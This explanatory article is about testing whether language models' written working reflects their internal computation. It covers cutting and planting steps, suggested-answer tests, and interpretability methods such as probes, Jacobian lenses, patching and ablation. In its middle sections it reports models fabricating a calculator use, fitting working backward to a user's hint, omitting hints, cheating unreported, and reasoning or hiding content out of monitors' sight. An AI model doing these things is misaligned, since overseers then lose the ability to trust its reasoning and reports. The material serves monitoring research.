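*Chain of Thought Monitorability* (Korbak, Balesni and colleagues, 2025) gives a theoretical reason to expect such a jump. It argues that a transformer has to use its written text for long chains of reasoning, because a single forward pass has too few layers to hold them. If so, the written working is most trustworthy when the problem is too hard to solve without it.

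Deleting lines also deletes tokens, which removes forward passes that the network could have used for calculation regardless of what the lines contained. To separate the two effects, the tester can replace the deleted lines with dots that take up the same number of tokens. If the model still gets the payment right, it needed the extra passes but not the steps. If it fails with the dots but succeeds with the real lines, it needed their content.

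A right answer after the working is cut short shows only that the network can produce the answer without the missing steps. It may still have used those steps in the full reply, much as a person who knows that 7 × 8 is 56 may still read it off a page.

### Plant an error

Planting an error tests whether the model uses a written step. In the working for the textbook loan, the tester changes 6.0226 to 7.0226 and deletes everything after that line, so no correct figure remains for the model to copy. The model then finishes the calculation.

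If the model continues from the altered line, it calculates 1,000 × 7.0226 / 6.0226 and gives 1,166.04, which means it used the written step. An answer of 1,199.10 means it did not, although the reason can vary.

| Answer | Likely explanation |
|---|---|
| 1,166.04 | The model used the planted number |
| 1,199.10, with no comment | The payment came from somewhere else, such as recall, or the model corrected the error silently |
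| 1,199.10, after a remark that the power should be 6.0226 | The model noticed the error and corrected it |
| 1,398.20 | The model put 7.0226 in the numerator but the correct 5.0226 in the denominator |

A model that corrects the error has processed the step and compared it with something, so the working has some effect on its output. Scoring every 1,199.10 as "working ignored" would count careful checking as unfaithfulness.

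The model is less likely to detect a subtler error, such as swapping the last two digits to give 6.0262. This leads to a payment of 1,198.96, which is only 14 cents from the true one but still easy to tell apart. Using the unusual loan also helps. Changing 5.66536 to 6.66536 should then produce 1,145.92, so if the model still gives 1,182.77, it probably recalculated the power, either internally or in new working. The tester should also run the test with the line unchanged, to check that interrupting the model doesn't by itself cause wrong answers.

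An answer of 1,166.04 shows that the division depended on the written power, but not how the model got 6.0226. That number appears in printed compound interest tables, so the model could have recalled it and then used it to compute the division.

Even when a model needs its written working to reach an answer, the working can also omit something that influenced that answer. *Chain of Thought Monitoring Can Fail Even When CoT Is Necessary* (2026) reports intervention experiments on four models from the Qwen-3 and Gemma-4 families. In one example, a difficult medical diagnosis that required written working, the patient's sex strongly affected which answers the model gave, but the working almost never mentioned this influence. Cutting and planting can't expose such an omission because they act only on the written steps. The tester has to change the question instead. In the loan example, the tester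 could add that the borrower hopes to pay less than 1,150 a month and check whether the calculated payment changes.

### A real square root and two invented cosines

Anthropic's researchers could compare Claude 3.5 Haiku's written steps with its internal activity. In March 2025, Lindsey and colleagues reported three cases in which they looked for the features that led to each written number. Features are patterns of activity in the model that often correspond to a recognizable concept.

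One problem required the square root of 0.64, which is 0.8. The features showed that the model found the square root of 64, which is 8, and used it for the answer, so the written step was faithful.

Another problem required cos(23423), which the model can't work out directly. It wrote that it had used a calculator, although it had none, and gave a number. The researchers found no trace of a real calculation and concluded that the model was probably guessing. They called this "bullshitting" in the philosopher Harry Frankfurt's sense, which means making up an answer without regard for the truth.

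They also warned that their method is incomplete and could have missed a calculation. For instance, the model might have based its guess on the fact that the cosine of a random angle is most likely to be near 1 or −1. A third of all angles have a cosine above 0.866 or below −0.866, although those values make up only about 13% of the possible range. A guess based on this would be a crude heuristic, very different from the calculation in the model's written working.

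In the remaining case, the model had to compute the same cosine, but the user claimed to have worked out the final answer by hand as 4. After finding the cosine, the model was supposed to multiply it by 5. Its features showed that it worked backward instead, dividing the user's 4 by 5 and writing 0.8 as the cosine. The true value, with the angle in radians, is about 0.755. The written working still presented the answer as calculated from the cosine.

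The researchers then suppressed each group of features in this backward route, and each time the features further along weakened, as the traced route predicted. Suppressing the features for "4", "5" or "divide by 5" moved the model's response away from 0.8. Suppressing those for "4 / 5 → 0.8" or for saying "8" made the model less likely to write an 8. These changes show that the user's suggestion helped produce the cosine the model wrote.

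They also changed the suggested answer in both kinds of problem. For the cosine, the model's working consistently ended at whatever answer the user suggested. For the square root, the model always found that the root of 64 is 8 and ended with the right answer, though sometimes after second-guessing itself.

Three chosen examples can't show how often Claude invents its working. Lindsey and colleagues describe the setting as somewhat artificial and say they had a clear idea of what they would find. They also can't explain why the model relied on the hint, because their method doesn't trace why attention heads attend to one part of the text rather than another. The cases show that one model can write both kinds of working, and the difficulty of the step may determine which kind it writes.

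### Suggest a wrong answer

Changing the suggested answer doesn't require access to the model's internals, so this test also works on ChatGPT. The tester turns off Python, because a program would calculate the right power whatever the user suggested. The tester then asks about the unusual loan in several new chats. One message adds "I worked it out by hand and got 1,190.40", another gives 1,171.25, and a third makes no suggestion.

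Backward working leaves a trace in the power. If g stands for (1+r)^n, the loan formula is M = P·r·g / (g − 1), and solving for g gives:

g = M / (M − P·r)

For this loan, P·r is 974 and the true value of 1.00487^357 is 5.66536, which gives a payment of 1,182.77. To make its working lead to a suggested payment of 1,190.40, ChatGPT has to write the power as about 5.501. For a suggestion of 1,171.25, it has to write about 5.938. If the written power changes with the suggestion in this way, ChatGPT fitted its working to the user's number. If the power stays near 5.665 and the payment near 1,182.77, the suggestion had no visible effect. ChatGPT might also write the correct power and then state the suggested payment. In that case the last line contradicts the ones above it, and checking the steps with a calculator will show where.

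Only one value of the power leads to a given payment, so the fitted step is easy to recognize. In other kinds of questions, the answer constrains the working less. *Does Out-of-Sight Equal Out-of-Mind in CoT Monitorability?* (Ferreira, Aziz and Titov, 2026) tested how well monitors could detect that a model had relied on a hint, in mathematics and in question answering. It compared ordinary written working with methods that replace it with internal vectors. Detection depended less on whether the model wrote its reasoning in words than on the monitor's access to the model's internals and on properties of the task, such as whether the correct answer constrains the reasoning behind it.

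Models often use a hint without mentioning it. Exame's *IA escreve justificativas falsas para as próprias respostas* (2026), a Brazilian news report, describes an experiment that Anthropic published in April 2025. Researchers gave two models hints about test questions and looked at the cases where the hint changed the answer. Claude 3.7 Sonnet mentioned the hint in 25% of these cases and DeepSeek R1 in 39%. When the researchers rewarded models for choosing wrong answers that matched the hints, the models often wrote false justifications for those answers.

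Kerem Zaman and Shashank Srivastava argued in July 2026 that checking whether an explanation mentions a hint is too crude a test of unfaithfulness. According to Exame, they showed that a hint can shape the written steps without being mentioned in them. For some models, more than half of the explanations that had failed for not mentioning the hint passed other measures of faithfulness. In the loan test, a power of 5.501 fits their argument. The working never mentions the suggestion, but the suggestion determined that number, and a reader can find the influence by recalculating it.

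Reading the working without testing it can make a reader's judgement worse. Exame also reports a security simulation by the UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government research organisation, in which GPT-6.2 Astra had to flag violations by GPT-6 Astra. It missed 19% of the violations when it saw only a record of the actions, and 51% when it also saw the full reasoning. A plausible explanation may have led the monitor to pass actions that it would otherwise have flagged, but OpenAI's published account doesn't give a reason for the difference or the number of records, and the task was not mathematical.

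### Why asking the model is weak evidence

Asking ChatGPT whether it calculated the payment or remembered it proves little, because a model can misdescribe its own working even on a much easier problem. Anthropic's *Tracing the thoughts of a large language model* (2025) describes asking Claude how it had worked out that 36 + 59 is 95. Claude described the method taught in schools, which adds the 6 and the 9 and carries the 1. The network had instead combined a rough total with a separately found last digit.

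Anthropic's explanation is that the model learned to explain arithmetic by imitating explanations people wrote, but learned to do arithmetic separately, without such text to guide it. Training rewards an explanation that resembles a textbook, whether or not it matches the network's own method. If asked how it got the loan payment, ChatGPT will probably say it used the payment formula, because a person would say that, even if it recalled the payment whole.

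Models' reports can also be unreliable about behaviour that is far easier to observe than internal arithmetic. AISI tested models for what it calls cheating, or completing a task by unintended or unauthorised means. Every model tried to cheat, and the models did not reliably report this when asked. Often they hadn't reasoned about it in their written working either. A model can usually reread a text record of its actions but has no such record of its internal arithmetic, so there is even less reason to trust its reports about that arithmetic.

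Self-reports can still be accurate. When ChatGPT explains an earlier answer, its attention heads can read vectors that the network computed while writing that answer, so some information about the original process is still available. Claude's written working for the square root also matched its internals, so a written account can be right. But there is no reason to expect accuracy in any particular case, because a model can write an equally fluent account whether or not it is accurate.

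Training could make written working more informative. *Monitorability Is Trainable* (2026) treats working as a learned representation whose contents depend on the pressures of training, rather than as a complete account of the model's computation. The paper describes a training method that uses no feedback from a monitor, so the model has no particular monitor to learn to evade. When other training had made a model's working less informative, for example by pushing the model to write less or to get past a monitor, the method substantially reversed the damage. In undamaged models, it helped monitors predict safety-related behaviour on three benchmarks. These results concern working written before the answer, so they don't establish that a model can accurately explain an answer afterwards.

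A self-report can still give the tester an idea to check. If ChatGPT says it doubled the known payment on a loan of 100,000, the tester can ask for the payment on 100,000, and then for the payment on a loan whose half is not a familiar amount. The tester then has evidence from the answers and doesn't have to rely on the explanation.

### Stronger models write less of it down

The argument that long calculations must pass through the text depends on how much a network can do without writing, and that amount is growing. In *Evidence & Trends in AI Monitorability* (December 2026), Taylor, Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues reported on tests that AISI runs on leading models before their release. They found that many of the properties that let people oversee a model were weakening, some faster than they had expected. AISI's *How AI systems are becoming harder to monitor* (2026) summarizes the same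 work.

One of these tests used mathematics problems and allowed no written working. According to a Chinese news report, 凤凰网's *AI学会“心算”还能躲监控* (2026), GPT-6 Astra solved problems that would take a strong competition student about 40 minutes, while the best earlier model tested could only solve problems that would take the student about 6 minutes. These times are estimates of the problems' difficulty, not how long the models took. A model that can solve 40-minute problems without written working could plausibly do much of a loan calculation the same way.

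AISI also told models to leave particular content out of their reasoning. Recent models did this better than earlier ones, though 凤凰网 reports that they still struggled to keep the content out when the reasoning ran to tens of thousands of words. Because the models were explicitly told to omit content, the result doesn't show how often they do so in ordinary use.

Some of the growth in unwritten reasoning seems to come from better prediction of text. Researchers measure this with perplexity:

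perplexity = exp(−(1/N) · Σ ln pᵢ)

Here N is the number of tokens in a test text and pᵢ is the probability the model gave to the token that actually came next. A lower perplexity means the model predicted the text better. If a model gives three successive tokens probabilities of 1/2, 1/4 and 1/8, its perplexity is 4, as if it had been choosing among four equally likely tokens each time.

*What affects chain-of-thought monitorability across the model lifecycle?* (Jeffrey Wang and colleagues, OpenAI, 2026) found that models with lower perplexity after pretraining reason better without written working. Some changes to the architecture had the same effect. Reinforcement learning, which rewards a model for good outputs, and training on text written by other models could increase a model's control over what its working contains. OpenAI calls the ability to reason without working and the ability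 to control its contents imperfect proxies for how well people can monitor a model. It still expects working to become less revealing as models become more intelligent.

*Hillclimbing perplexity is bad for chain-of-thought monitorability* (draganover, 2026), a LessWrong post, collects further evidence of a strong correlation between perplexity and reasoning without written working. According to the post, OpenAI and Anthropic have both published perplexity scores and are discussing how to move beyond monitoring written reasoning. Lower perplexity usually comes with more computing power and better training data, so the correlation alone can't show which of these produces the ability. The cause matters little to someone testing a formula, because these changes arrive together in each new generation of models.

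The looped design reported for GPT-6 Astra may add to the effect. Understanding AI's *OpenAI’s ironic credibility problem* describes a recent architectural change that seems to make OpenAI's models more capable but may make their reasoning less transparent. The Stack's *OpenAI admits "monitorability" has tumbled for its new Astra model* quotes OpenAI's model card, which reports a "substantial decrease" in monitorability compared with previous models. At most output lengths, Astra's reasoning was significantly harder to monitor than GPT-5.6 Sol's. In ChatGPT, these results apply most directly to the Pro level, where users may expect the most careful working.

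Written working is still useful evidence. *Monitoring Monitorability* found that leading models were generally, though not perfectly, monitorable. It also found that reading the working was more useful than seeing actions alone, and that longer working was typically more revealing. If a reply writes out a dozen intermediate powers, a reader can check each one, and someone running an open model can plant an error in any of them.

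A tester using a strong model therefore needs a harder loan. If the model gives 1,182.77 with all its working removed, the tester can make the interest rate change every five years, so that each new payment depends on the balance left by the one before. The tester can add rate changes until the model fails without its working, and only then plant errors in that working. This ensures that the test covers a calculation the model can't do without writing out the steps.

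## Look inside an open model: the methods and what each can show

Behavioural tests show what a model can do, but not whether it computed an intermediate value to reach its answer. With an open model, a tester can check that directly.

The methods for looking inside an open model support claims of different strength. A value is present if someone can read it from the network's activations. It is used if changing it changes the answer in the way the calculation predicts. A component is necessary if the model fails without it, and sufficient if the model still succeeds with the other components of its kind disabled. People often mistake evidence that a value is present for proof that the model used it, and most of the controls below guard against that.

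### Choose a model and a prompt

OpenAI's gpt-oss is the public model most closely related to ChatGPT, but it is awkward to study because changing an activation in one layer can change which feed-forward blocks run in the next. The tester can keep the same blocks running, or start with an ordinary Llama or Qwen model, as most published studies do.

The answer should be a single token, so that one forward pass produces it. Llama 3 and gpt-oss have a token for every whole number up to 999, while Qwen3 splits numbers into single digits. The payment of 1,199.10 is too long for this, but a smaller loan question works:

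> A borrower owes 80,000 at 0.5% interest a month. The first payment covers that month's interest plus 250 of the debt, so it comes to $

The answer is 650. The obvious way to get it involves calculating the interest, 400, which doesn't appear in the prompt. The prompt ends with a dollar sign because these tokenizers put the space before a number in a separate token, so without the sign the model's next token would probably be a space.

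The tester needs a few hundred versions of the prompt with different loans, rates and extra payments, and should keep only those the model answers correctly. Naganna and colleagues used 200 correctly solved prompts for each operation and format. They used 100 to find the important neurons and the other 100 to test them, which guards against mistaking a chance pattern in the first set for a real one.

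### Probes

A linear probe predicts a value from the residual stream with a weighted sum:

ŷ = w · h + b

Here h is the residual stream at one layer and token position, and ŷ is the predicted value, such as the interest. The tester fits the weights w and the constant b on most of the prompts, without changing the network, and checks the predictions on the rest. Good predictions show that the value is present at that layer and position.

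Probes also help researchers quickly decide which layers to study. In Llama-3-8B, which has 32 layers, layer 19 was the first at which a probe on the last token identified more than half of the answers to arithmetic questions. This was true of bare sums, code and word problems, so Naganna and colleagues searched for important neurons only from layer 16 onward.

A probe can predict the interest even if the network never computes it. If every loan in the test charges 0.5%, the interest is always one two-hundredth of the debt, so a probe can predict it perfectly by reading the debt. The tester should vary the rate, then try to predict the interest from the debt and the rate alone, without the network. Another control applies the same probe to an untrained copy of the network with random weights. Random weights can mix the inputs in ways that let a probe read new combinations of them, so if the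 probe does equally well there, its success is not evidence of anything the model learned.

### The logit lens and the Jacobian lens

To train a probe, the tester must already have a value in mind. A lens instead ranks every token in the vocabulary by how strongly the residual stream at some layer points to it. The simplest version is the logit lens:

lens(h_ℓ) = softmax(W_U · norm(h_ℓ))

The vector h_ℓ is the residual stream after layer ℓ, norm is the network's final rescaling step, and W_U is the matrix that turns the last layer's stream into logits. Applying norm and W_U directly to h_ℓ shows which token the model would write if it skipped the remaining layers.

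This works well in late layers but is unreliable in early ones, because the network encodes information differently there. *Reading Fine-Tuning Diffs Through Lenses* (2026) cites research in which the logit lens favoured some tokens regardless of content and failed entirely on two families of open models, BLOOM and OPT.

In July 2026, Anthropic researchers introduced the Jacobian lens to correct for the difference in encoding. Gurnee and colleagues (2026), in *Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models*, define it as follows:

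J_ℓ = E[∂h_final,t′ / ∂h_ℓ,t]

lens(h_ℓ) = softmax(W_U · norm(J_ℓ h_ℓ))

The derivative measures how a small change to the stream at layer ℓ and position t changes the final stream at position t′, which is t or a later position. E is the average over positions and 1,000 varied prompts. The resulting matrix, J_ℓ, approximates the combined effect of all the layers after ℓ.

Suppose the residual stream has only two numbers, and the later layers swap them. The model writes "400" when the final stream is (0, 1) and "the" when it is (1, 0). An earlier stream of (1, 0) therefore leads to "400", but the logit lens decodes it as "the". The Jacobian lens applies the swap first, so it decodes the same stream as "400".

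*J-Space* (2026), a community article on Hugging Face, compares the lenses on Gemma 3 4B, an open Google model with 34 layers, using the prompt "FACT: the animal that spins webs has". With the logit lens, "spider" and "legs" appeared only after layer 26, and "eight" at layer 29. With the Jacobian lens, "spiders" appeared at layer 21 and ranked first in layers 22 to 24. The gap between the lenses can be smaller. In a test on the open model Minerva-7B, *Knowing, and Saying It Only When Asked* (2026) found suppressed tokens, meaning tokens kept out of the model's answer, in 25 prompts with the Jacobian lens and 21 with the logit lens at the depths where both did best.

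Both lenses can display only concepts that have their own token. "400" is one token in Llama 3 but three in Qwen3, so neither lens can show it as a single entry in Qwen3. According to the survey *Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026), the Jacobian lens works best within a certain range of layers.

It is easy to read too much into a list of tokens that contains the expected word. To check, the tester can count how often "400" appears for loans whose interest is 390 or 410. If it appears about as often as it does when the interest is 400, the lens is detecting the general size of the number, or only a common round figure.

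An outsider can fit a lens with little compute. *J-lens / R-lens / Template-lens artifacts* provides ready-made lenses for open models, each computed from only 25 prompts.

### The dispute over the Jacobian lens

Gurnee and colleagues went beyond reading and tested whether Claude used the concepts that the lens displayed. For the prompt "The number of legs on the animal that spins webs is", the lens showed "spider" in the middle layers. Each token has a direction in the residual stream, its lens vector. The researchers measured how much of the stream lay along the vectors for "spider" and "ant", then exchanged the two amounts:

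h′ = h + V(σ(c) − c)

V contains the two vectors, c contains the two amounts, and σ swaps the amounts, so a c of (3, 0.5) becomes (0.5, 3). The rest of the stream stays the same. Claude Sonnet 4.5's answer changed from 8 to 6, the number of legs on an ant. Across 50 two-step questions, such swaps produced the expected new answer in 70% of trials on Sonnet 4.5 and Opus 4.5, and in 54% on Haiku 4.5.

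The swap might instead have inserted the answer directly, if the vector for "ant" already contains some of the vector for "6". To test this, the researchers also swapped the answers themselves. The animal swap took effect about 17% earlier in the network than the answer swap, which suggests that Claude worked out the animal first and then used it.

A concept can also appear in the lens without affecting the answer. When Claude read a Spanish passage, "Spanish" showed up in the lens regardless of the task. Swapping it for "French" changed the author Claude named from García Márquez to Victor Hugo, but Claude still continued the passage in Spanish. So the lens can show that a concept is present, but a swap is needed to tell whether the model uses it for a given task.

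The swaps were least dependable for numbers, the content that matters in a formula. In a test with countries, months, animals and number words, 76 of 192 swaps gave the expected answer. Swaps worked best for countries and poorly for number words. Claude may compute with small numbers outside the part of the stream that the lens reads, or its internal code for a number may not match the lens vector for that number's token. So if swapping "400" for "410" leaves the loan answer at 650, the model may still have used the interest.

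*A Review of Anthropic's Global Workspace Paper*, an outside review that Anthropic requested, accepts the main finding that models store intermediate results in a kind of working memory that the lens can partly read. It also reports reproducing the core results on the open model Qwen 3.6 27B. On some of those prompts, however, swapping the answer worked about as well as swapping the intermediate concept, so the control that supported the claim for Claude did not always support it for Qwen. The reviewer recommends using the lens more to generate hypotheses than to confirm them, and expects many false positives.

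A replication on GPT-2 failed. In GPT-2 small, the logit lens ranked the model's own next token higher than the Jacobian lens did at all 11 layers tested, and in GPT-2 medium it did so at 22 of 23. This comparison favours the logit lens because it rewards early signs of the next token, whereas the Jacobian lens should also reveal concepts the model never writes. But the Jacobian lens was also worse at predicting the five tokens after the current one, which this bias explains less well. GPT-2 is tiny by current standards, and the logit lens works unusually well on it, so the result is weak evidence against the findings on Claude, but a good reason to check the Jacobian lens on known cases before relying on it in a small model.

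The same replication showed that the scores can mislead. A simplified version of the Jacobian lens seemed to do best at 7 of the 11 layers, but across 60 prompts it ranked only nine different tokens first, all of them generic filler. Common tokens score well on average even when the lens has detected nothing, so testers should read the tokens as well as their scores.

Later versions addressed the noise in early layers. *R-lens*, a post on the Alignment Forum, changes how the derivatives pass back through the network so that fewer errors build up. For the prompt "The capital of the country where sushi originated is", "Japan" appeared at layer 2 instead of layer 14. The change had no advantage on the smallest models. In October, Ayonrinde and Lindsey (2026) introduced the J++ lens in *Circuits Updates*. It sorts the activations at each layer into groups, computes a separate Jacobian for each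 group, and gives little weight to groups with poor readings. They report that it reveals intermediate values more reliably than the two earlier lenses, but present the work as preliminary.

### Activation patching

Swapping lens vectors is a special case of activation patching, which copies part of the network's internal state from one run into another. In the basic version, which needs no lens, the tester picks two prompts that differ in one number, such as "6+8=" and "6+9=", and saves one neuron's activation at the last token of "6+9=". The tester then runs "6+8=", replacing that neuron's activation with the saved one.

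Naganna and colleagues measure the result with the indirect effect:

IE = ½ · [(P\*(r′) − P(r′)) / P(r′) + (P(r) − P\*(r)) / P\*(r)]

Here r is the answer to the original prompt, 14, and r′ is the answer to the other prompt, 15. P is a token's probability before the patch and P\* its probability after. Suppose the patch lowers the probability of 14 from 0.80 to 0.50 and raises the probability of 15 from 0.05 to 0.20. The indirect effect is then ½ · (0.15/0.05 + 0.30/0.50) = ½ · (3 + 0.6) = 1.8.

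Because the formula uses relative changes, it can exaggerate small effects. If the probability of 15 rises from 0.001 to 0.01 while that of 14 stays at 0.80, the score is 4.5, although the model is still just as likely to answer 14. The tester should look at the probabilities themselves before calling a neuron important.

One layer of Llama-3-8B has about 14,000 neurons, so patching each of them separately takes a long time. Attribution patching estimates all the effects at once by multiplying the difference between a neuron's two activations by the slope of the outcome with respect to that activation:

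IE ≈ (a_other − a_original) · ∂m/∂a

Here a is the neuron's activation and m is the indirect effect as a function of a. The estimate is exact only if the outcome changes linearly with a, so Naganna and colleagues used it to shortlist 2,000 neurons per layer. They then actually patched each of those neurons and kept the best 200.

A successful patch shows that the component carries information that affects the answer. False positives usually come from disruption, since any large enough change can push a network away from 14. If the component carries the sum, patching it should move the answer toward 15. Patching the same number of randomly chosen neurons should have little effect. When Naganna and colleagues repaired wrong answers, random neurons repaired almost none. *Verbalizing Multi-Token Concepts in LLMs* (2026) includes a similar control for directions in the residual stream, adding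 a random direction at the same strength as the real one.

Failed patches prove less than successful ones. *What Would Falsify It?* (2026) proposes counting a positive result only if it passes such a control, and reading a negative result only as "not established". The model may hold the same information at another position or layer, or in a combination of neurons that no single patch covers.

### Interchange in a learned subspace

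The interest might be spread over thousands of numbers in the residual stream, mixed with everything else the model is tracking. Patching the whole stream would replace all of it, while patching one neuron might replace too little. Distributed alignment search instead learns which few directions in the stream carry one particular value. The patch then replaces only that part:

h = h_o + R(Rᵀh_c − Rᵀh_o)

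The vector h_o is the stream in the original run, and h_c is the stream in the run that supplies the new value. The columns of R are the learned directions, which are at right angles to one another. If the stream has two numbers and the only learned direction is (1, 0), patching from (7, 1) into (2, 5) changes only the first number and gives (7, 5).

To find R, the tester specifies the answer the model should give after each patch, then adjusts R, with the model's weights fixed, until the model gives that answer as often as possible. Feucht, Haklay and colleagues (2026) did this in *Arithmetic in the Wild* for questions about months in Llama-3.1-8B. If the original question asks for two months after April and the patch brings in October from another question, the model should answer December. They used at most eight directions for the months and measured how often the patched model gave the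 predicted answer.

The result also showed where the model used the starting month. The patch worked almost every time when applied just before the MLP block of layer 18, but its success rate was about 80 percentage points lower just after the block. This suggests that the block had combined the month with the number to be added.

The search accepts any directions that produce the required answer, so it may find some that steer the model without being part of its normal calculation. Testing on new prompts helps to catch this, and testing on a different task is a stronger check. Feucht and colleagues patched the internal state from "6+8=" into unrelated month questions, using directions they had learned separately for each task. The model then tended to answer February, which is month 14 if the count continues past December. It gave the predicted months about as often as it answers month questions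 correctly without a patch. Directions that worked only for the training prompts would be unlikely to transfer so well.

### Ablation and the faithfulness ratio

Patching doesn't show whether the model can work without a component. Ablation tests this by switching the component off, usually by setting its activation to zero or to its average over many prompts. Using the average is less disruptive, since the rest of the network may never normally receive a zero.

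The tester can ablate either the suspected circuit or everything else. The circuit is necessary if the model fails without it, and sufficient if the model succeeds with the circuit alone. Feucht and colleagues ran both tests on 28 neurons, about 0.2% of the MLP neurons in layer 18. Ablating them cut accuracy on sums from 95% to 24%. When they were the only neurons left active in that layer's MLP block, accuracy was still 86%. The other layers kept working in both tests, so the results apply only to layer 18.

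Faithfulness expresses sufficiency as a single number:

faithfulness = (circuit − none) / (whole − none)

Each term is the correct answer's logit divided by the highest logit of any token. "Whole" is the intact model, "none" is the model with everything ablated, and "circuit" is the model with only the circuit kept. Suppose the intact model gives the correct answer a logit of 20, the highest of any token. Its score is 20/20 = 1. With everything ablated, the correct answer's logit is 4 and the highest is 16, so the score is 4/16 = 0.25. With only the circuit kept, the correct answer's logit is 17 and the highest is 20, so the score is 17/20 = 0.85. Faithfulness is then (0.85 − 0.25) / (1 − 0.25) = 0.8.

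A circuit can be 80% faithful and still give the wrong answer, as in this example, where another token has the highest logit. The tester should therefore report accuracy next to the ratio.

A circuit's faithfulness score also depends on which parts of the model the tester leaves intact. Naganna and colleagues ablated all attention heads and MLP neurons for the "none" score, but when they tested a circuit, they kept every attention head and the first 16 layers intact. Those parts may recover some of the score by themselves, so even a poor circuit could look fairly faithful. The right comparison is a random set of the same number of neurons, tested with the same parts intact, and the real circuits consistently beat these random ones.

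Removing a component that the whole network depends on will ruin the arithmetic even if the component has nothing to do with numbers, so a test of necessity can give a false positive. To check for this, the tester can ablate the same component while the model does something else, such as completing ordinary sentences. The test can also miss a circuit that the model does use, because another component may take over when that circuit is removed.

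### A readable value that the answer did not depend on

Darade and Thorat (2026), in *Represented Is Not Computed*, used several of these methods to find out whether a network used the intermediate values that probes could read from it. They chose a task with a known formula. Given a number N, a base B and a position D, the network had to give one digit of N written in base B:

digit = ⌊N / B^D⌋ mod B

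Position 0 is the rightmost digit. For N = 255, B = 16 and D = 1, the steps are 16^1 = 16, then 255/16 ≈ 15.94, which rounds down to 15. Dividing 15 by 16 leaves a remainder of 15, which is the answer. These steps show which intermediate values to look for. Darade and Thorat trained three small ten-layer transformers on the task. The networks were right 99.83% of the time on combinations of N and B held out of training.

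The probes seemed to confirm that the networks followed the formula. The table gives R², which is 1 for perfect prediction and 0 for a probe that does no better than guessing the average.

| Value | Read from the network | Predicted from N, B and D alone |
|---|---|---|
| B^D | 1.00 | 0.25 |
| N / B^D | 0.96 | 0.50 |
| ⌊N / B^D⌋ | 0.96 | 0.50 |
| The final digit | 0.94 | 0.33 |

The power and both quotients were most readable at the token for D, and the final digit was most readable late in the network, where it produces the answer. Someone following the formula would produce them in the same order. However, the intermediate values were already substantially readable in an untrained control network, in some cases nearly as readable as after training.

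The researchers then tested what the output positions took from the token for D. Blocking attention to that token in every layer cut accuracy to 32%, but blocking it only in layers 4 to 9 left accuracy at 99.75%, which means the network relied mainly on information from that token in the early layers.

To find out what that token supplied, they replaced the keys and values that the output positions read from it with those from another prompt. If the token was supplying the quotient, patching from a prompt with N = 100, for example, should change the answer from 15 to 6, because 100/16 rounds down to 6.

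| What differed in the other prompt | Kept the original answer | Switched to the other prompt's answer |
|---|---|---|
| N only | 100% | 0% |
| B only | 100% | 0% |
| D only | 0% | 99.84% |

The output positions used that token only to determine which digit to give. A simple probe could read the quotient there, but changing it along this route did not affect the output. A search for the most important attention connections supported this. N, B and D reached the output by mostly separate routes, and about a fifth of the possible connections were enough for 93% accuracy.

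Darade and Thorat did not work out how the output positions combine the three numbers, so the networks may still compute a quotient there. The networks were also small and trained on one task, so the experiment doesn't show that language models generally ignore values that a probe can read. The spider swap is evidence that Claude uses some such values. But the experiment does show that a network may not use values even when a probe can read them almost perfectly and in an order that matches the formula.

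The same test works for the loan. Suppose a probe can read the interest of 400 at some token in the prompt. The tester can patch what the last position reads from that token, using a prompt about a debt of 82,000, where the interest is 410. If the model takes the interest from that token, the answer should change from 650 to 660. But the answer could also change to 660 if the model takes the debt from that token and calculates the interest later. To distinguish these cases, the tester can patch from a prompt with a debt of 40,000 at 1.0%, where the interest is still 400. If this patch leaves the answer at 650 while the first changes it to 660, the model is probably using the interest itself.

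### Attribution graphs

All these tests start from a component or value the tester has chosen. An attribution graph maps many candidates at once and shows how they might fit together. Lindsey and colleagues used this method to study Claude's additions and the cosine values it made up.

Researchers first train a second network to rewrite the output of the MLP layers as a sum of learned features, only a few of which are active at a time. Each feature active on a prompt becomes a point in the graph. The weight of an arrow from one feature to another is the first feature's activation times the strength of its connection to the second. If a feature for "interest of about 400" has an activation of 4 and a connection of 0.5 to a feature for "answer between 600 and 700", it contributes 2 to that feature. The contributions add up this way because the method holds the attention patterns fixed.

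Learned features can represent ideas that have no single token, such as "interest owed on a debt", which a lens would miss. But they cost more to produce than a lens, and *J-Space* notes that the expense of training a comprehensive set is a barrier outside large laboratories. Most testers will therefore need a model that already has published features.

A graph is only a hypothesis about how the model reached its answer. It describes the substitute network, which may get the same result in a different way, and people choose the features' labels by looking at examples. The tester should check how much of the original activity the features fail to reproduce, then suppress a feature in the original model and see whether later features weaken as the graph predicts. In the loan example, suppressing the interest feature should weaken the feature for "answer between 600 and 700" and make 650 less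 likely. Suppressing random features of similar strength should have neither effect. Each graph covers a single prompt, so the tester has to repeat this for other loans before concluding that the model generally works that way.

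## What has been found inside models that do arithmetic

Researchers have mostly used these methods on sums of whole numbers that each fit into one token. None of the studies below traces a calculation as long as the loan payment, but a model that works out the payment inside its layers needs steps like the ones they trace. The studies reach different conclusions about whether such steps are recall, heuristics or an algorithm.

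### Adding on a clock

Researchers have found the clearest algorithms in small networks that learned only one task. One such task is modular addition, where counting starts again at zero when it reaches a fixed number. On a 12-hour clock, for example, 8 + 6 is 2.

*Language Models Use Trigonometry to Do Addition* (Kantamneni and Tegmark, 2025) summarizes earlier research on networks that do modular addition. In 2022, Liu and colleagues found that one-layer transformers could solve modular sums absent from their training data once they represented numbers as points on a circle. In 2023, Nanda and colleagues proposed that these networks add by combining angles, a method later named the "Clock" algorithm.

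On a 12-hour clock, each hour is 30°, so 8 is at 240° and 6 is at 180°. The network stores the cosine and sine of each angle, which are the coordinates of the point. It can combine them with two identities:

cos(α + β) = cos α · cos β − sin α · sin β

sin(α + β) = sin α · cos β + cos α · sin β

For 8 + 6, the cosine is (−0.5)(−1) − (−0.866)(0) = 0.5, and the sine is (−0.866)(−1) + (−0.5)(0) = 0.866. Those are the coordinates of the point at 60°, which is 2 o'clock.

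The identities hold for every pair of angles, so this is an algorithm in the strict sense. But Kantamneni and Tegmark say that Nanda's group couldn't isolate the step that applies them. Another group found that some one-layer networks use a different method, the "Pizza" algorithm, which uses the cosine of half the total angle. So even in a tiny network, correct answers and circular codes aren't enough to show which algorithm the network uses.

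Small networks can also learn to carry. Quirke, Neo and Barez (2024), in *Increasing Trust in Language Models through the Reuse of Verified Circuits*, trained two-layer transformers to add numbers of 5 to 10 digits. In the hardest cases, such as 44,444 + 55,556 = 100,000, the first digit of the answer depends on the last digits of the numbers being added. The networks sorted each pair of digits into one of three classes. A pair that adds to 10 or more always carries, a pair that adds to 9 carries only if the pair to its right does, and a pair with a smaller sum never carries. In this example, the last pair adds to 10 and the other four each add to 9, so the carry reaches the first digit of the answer.

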